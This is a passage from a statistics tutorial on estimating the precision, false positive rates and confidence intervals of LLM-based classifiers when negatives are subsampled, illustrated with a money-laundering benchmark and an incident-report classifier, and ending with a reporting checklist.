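In the formula, f is the average false positive rate over every negative in the collection, so a rate from hard negatives alone cannot replace it. In the worked example, the original prompt flagged 22.6% of the near misses, and using that rate for f gives a precision of 9.3%. Using the 12.9% rate from the combined set of 947 negatives gives 15.2%. Both are far below the true precision of 53.6%.

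Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for simulated bank transactions in *AMLworld-Compact*. One of their test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are money laundering. Asking an LLM about every transaction would be expensive, so they kept all 1,251 laundering transactions and only 2,502 legitimate ones. A program that flags everything has 33.3% precision on this reduced set and 0.123% on the full one.

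To recover the full figure, they recorded each transaction's chance of being in the reduced set:

1. Three other models scored every transaction. The researchers kept all 363 legitimate transactions with high scores, since these were the most likely false alarms.
2. They divided the other 1,014,055 legitimate transactions into three bands by difficulty and drew 713 at random from each.
3. Each transaction counts as one divided by its chance of selection. A high-scoring one was certain to be in the set, so it counts once. One of the 713 from a band of 334,638 counts 469 times.
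4. They add up the weighted true positives, false positives and misses, then calculate precision from the totals.

For the program that flags everything, the weighted false alarms total 363 + 1,014,055 = 1,014,418. Its precision is 1,251/1,015,669, or 0.123%, which equals the share of positives, as it should.

The seven LLMs tested had an unweighted precision of 32% to 34%. With the weights, their precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the share of illicit transactions, so they did no better than flagging everything. This may be partly because the prompts did not mark the transaction in question and left it out in 324 of 3,753 cases.

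Large weights make the estimates unstable. A reference model, which was not an LLM, found 711 of the illicit transactions with a precision of 85%. If it had also flagged one legitimate transaction with a weight of 469, its estimated precision would have dropped to 54%. To test the design, Nitarach and colleagues chose the hard cases with one type of model and evaluated another. The estimated F-measure was typically off by 0 to 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when they sampled legitimate transactions uniformly. Even so, the 95% intervals were on average 27 to 55 points wide.

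The incident team can weight its negatives in the same way. It splits the pool into the 1,000 articles closest to the labelled positives and the other 18,700. The 200 near misses all come from the first part. Of the 500 articles in the random draw, about 25 also fall there and 475 fall in the rest:

| Part of the pool | Articles labelled | Each counts as | Negatives found | Negatives flagged | Estimated negatives | Estimated false alarms |
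|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 1,000 | 225 | 4.4 | 189 | 43 | 840 | 191 |
| Other 18,700 | 475 | 39.4 | 474 | 5 | 18,660 | 197 |
| Whole pool | 700 | | 663 | 48 (7.2%) | 19,500 | 388 (2.0%) |

Weighting corrects the false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 2.0%. The 95% interval is roughly 1.4% to 3.3%, only a little narrower than the 1.1% to 3.7% from the random draw alone, because half of the estimated false alarms come from five articles that each count 39 times. Reading more articles from the other 18,700 would narrow the interval more than reading further near misses.

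The edited positives get no weight because they do not exist in the corpus. Articles that a keyword filter removed also get no weight, because the classifier never reads them. Submissions that editors rejected can be weighted only if the team knows how many of them the pool contains.

### Why a small false positive rate matters so much

Precision depends on the ratio f/r, so its uncertainty depends on the error in each rate relative to that rate's size. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, the range of possible precision is no wider than the larger of the two relative errors. Their example is a classifier with a recall of 60%, give or take 6 points, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, give or take 0.01 points. Both relative errors are 10%, so the range is at most 10 points wide. If the false positive rate is instead uncertain by 0.05 points, its relative error is 50% and the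 range can be as wide as 31 points.

For the incident classifier, the 300 labelled positives give a recall between 86% and 93%. That uncertainty alone puts precision between 52% and 54%. Uncertainty in the false positive rate has a larger effect. Labelling 1,000 random articles gives a rate between 1.3% and 3.1%, and so a precision between 43% and 64%. With the balanced set's 300 negatives, six false alarms are compatible with a rate from 0.9% to 4.3% and a precision from 35% to 71%. Three false alarms instead of six would lower the measured rate from 2% to 1% and raise the reported precision from 53.6% to about 70%.

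Narrowing the rate to between 1.8% and 2.2% would take about 19,000 random negatives, nearly the whole pool. Reading 200 flagged articles gave the same interval in the last section, so the formula is best kept for forecasts on collections the classifier hasn't run on yet.

A forecast also needs the prevalence in the new collection, which is often the least certain input. The team could label a random sample there, but if one article in 200 is an incident report, a sample of 500 would contain only two or three, too few for a precise estimate. It is more honest to give precision at several prevalences, as in the first table of this section. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* adds that recall and specificity can also vary with prevalence when the population changes. For example, an archive of technology blogs would probably contain more near misses than a general news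 archive, so f would be higher.

The team can use a bootstrap to estimate the interval around a weighted precision. This means resampling the labelled articles with replacement a few thousand times, keeping the number from each group fixed, and recalculating precision each time. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* compared six methods on medical data in which researchers had sampled the healthy patients, and found the bootstrap slightly better than the others. But the bootstrap fails when a group contains no false alarms, because every resample of that group also contains none.

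### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A missed incident may never come to light, while a false alarm takes up about five minutes of someone's time. In their 2025 review of LLM screening, Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting "lost evidence", which is one minus recall, and weighting misses relative to false alarms. Their default ratio is 10 to 1, though they admit having no independent rationale for it. They found five papers that claimed work savings, none of which had accounted for the harm from missed studies.

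They also propose a weighted MCC, which multiplies the counts of true positives and misses by 10 before calculating the coefficient. In the 2026 journal version, Madeyski and colleagues tried it on the results of Huotala and colleagues. One of those reviews had 9,695 papers, of which 515 were eligible:

| Model | Chosen by | Share of eligible papers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accuracy | 63.3% | 213 |
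| GPT-4.1 mini | MCC | 43.9% | 331 |
| GPT-4o | Weighted MCC | 5.8% | 1,743 |

The ordinary and weighted versions ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews that allowed a comparison. In those 12, the model with higher recall ranked first under the weighted version once a miss was treated as between 1.1 and 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Multiplying the positives by 10 is the same as calculating MCC for a collection with ten times as many positives. The weighted score therefore still depends on the class ratio, and a value from a balanced test set does not carry over to the corpus. It also doesn't measure the weighted total of errors. In one reanalysis, a strict threshold produced 16 misses and 17 false alarms, and a looser one produced 14 and 35. If one miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the weighted totals are almost identical (177 and 175), but the weighted MCC is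 much higher for the strict threshold (0.330 against 0.195).

A simpler method is to add up the errors, weighting each type by how bad it is, provided that the counts describe the corpus. In the corpus, as the earlier comparison of the two prompts showed, the original prompt is better only if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. On the balanced test set, the original would appear better even if the two errors were equally bad, because the set contains too few negatives for its extra false alarms to outweigh the misses it avoids.

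Users may find the workload easier to judge than any of these scores. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports recall, the number of papers to screen and the reduction in workload, each with a 95% interval. With the incident classifier, a person would read 840 articles instead of 20,000, or 96% fewer, and about half of the 840 would contain an incident report.

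### What to report

Huang and colleagues recommend publishing prevalence, recall and the false positive rate with any dataset that a classifier has built, because precision alone hides which of them changed. Besides the full confusion matrix, Madeyski and colleagues ask for a rule on unusable answers. They count a document that the model fails to classify as flagged, since a person would have to read it. A team that has built its own negatives also has to describe where they came from. For the worked example, the report might read:

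| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin of the positives | 300 articles from a volunteer-run incident database, which favours prominent events reported in English |
| Recall | 270 of 300 (90%, interval 86% to 93%); possibly lower for incidents that nobody has listed |
| Negatives and false alarms, by source | Random draw: 10 of 495. Near misses: 38 of 168. Submissions that editors rejected: 27 of 90. Edited positives: 47 of 94. Articles that failed a keyword filter: 0 of 100 |
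| Who labelled the candidates | People read the random draw and the near misses. An LLM labelled the other 300, and a person decided the cases it marked unsure |
| Links between labeller and classifier | The readers saw no model's answers. The LLM labeller comes from another developer but uses the same definition and probably shares training text. Its labels do not affect the precision estimates |
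| Audit of flagged articles | 63 incident reports in a random 200 of the 570 flagged pool articles |
| Audit of rejected articles | One incident report in a random 500 of 19,130, too few to estimate recall |
| Class ratio | About 39 negatives per positive in the corpus. Two lists of incidents put prevalence between 2.3% and 2.7% |
| False positive rate in the corpus | 2.0% after weighting (interval 1.4% to 3.3%) |
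| Precision for all 840 flagged articles | 54% (interval 49% to 58%), from the audit of flagged articles |
| Precision for articles not already in the database | 32% (interval 25% to 38%) |
| Forecast for an archive with a prevalence of 0.5% | 18%, or 12% to 24% given the interval for the false positive rate |

The weighted test set gives a separate estimate of 41% to 63% precision for all 840 articles, which is consistent with the audit but less certain. If there is room for only one figure, it should usually be the 32%, since most users already have the database.
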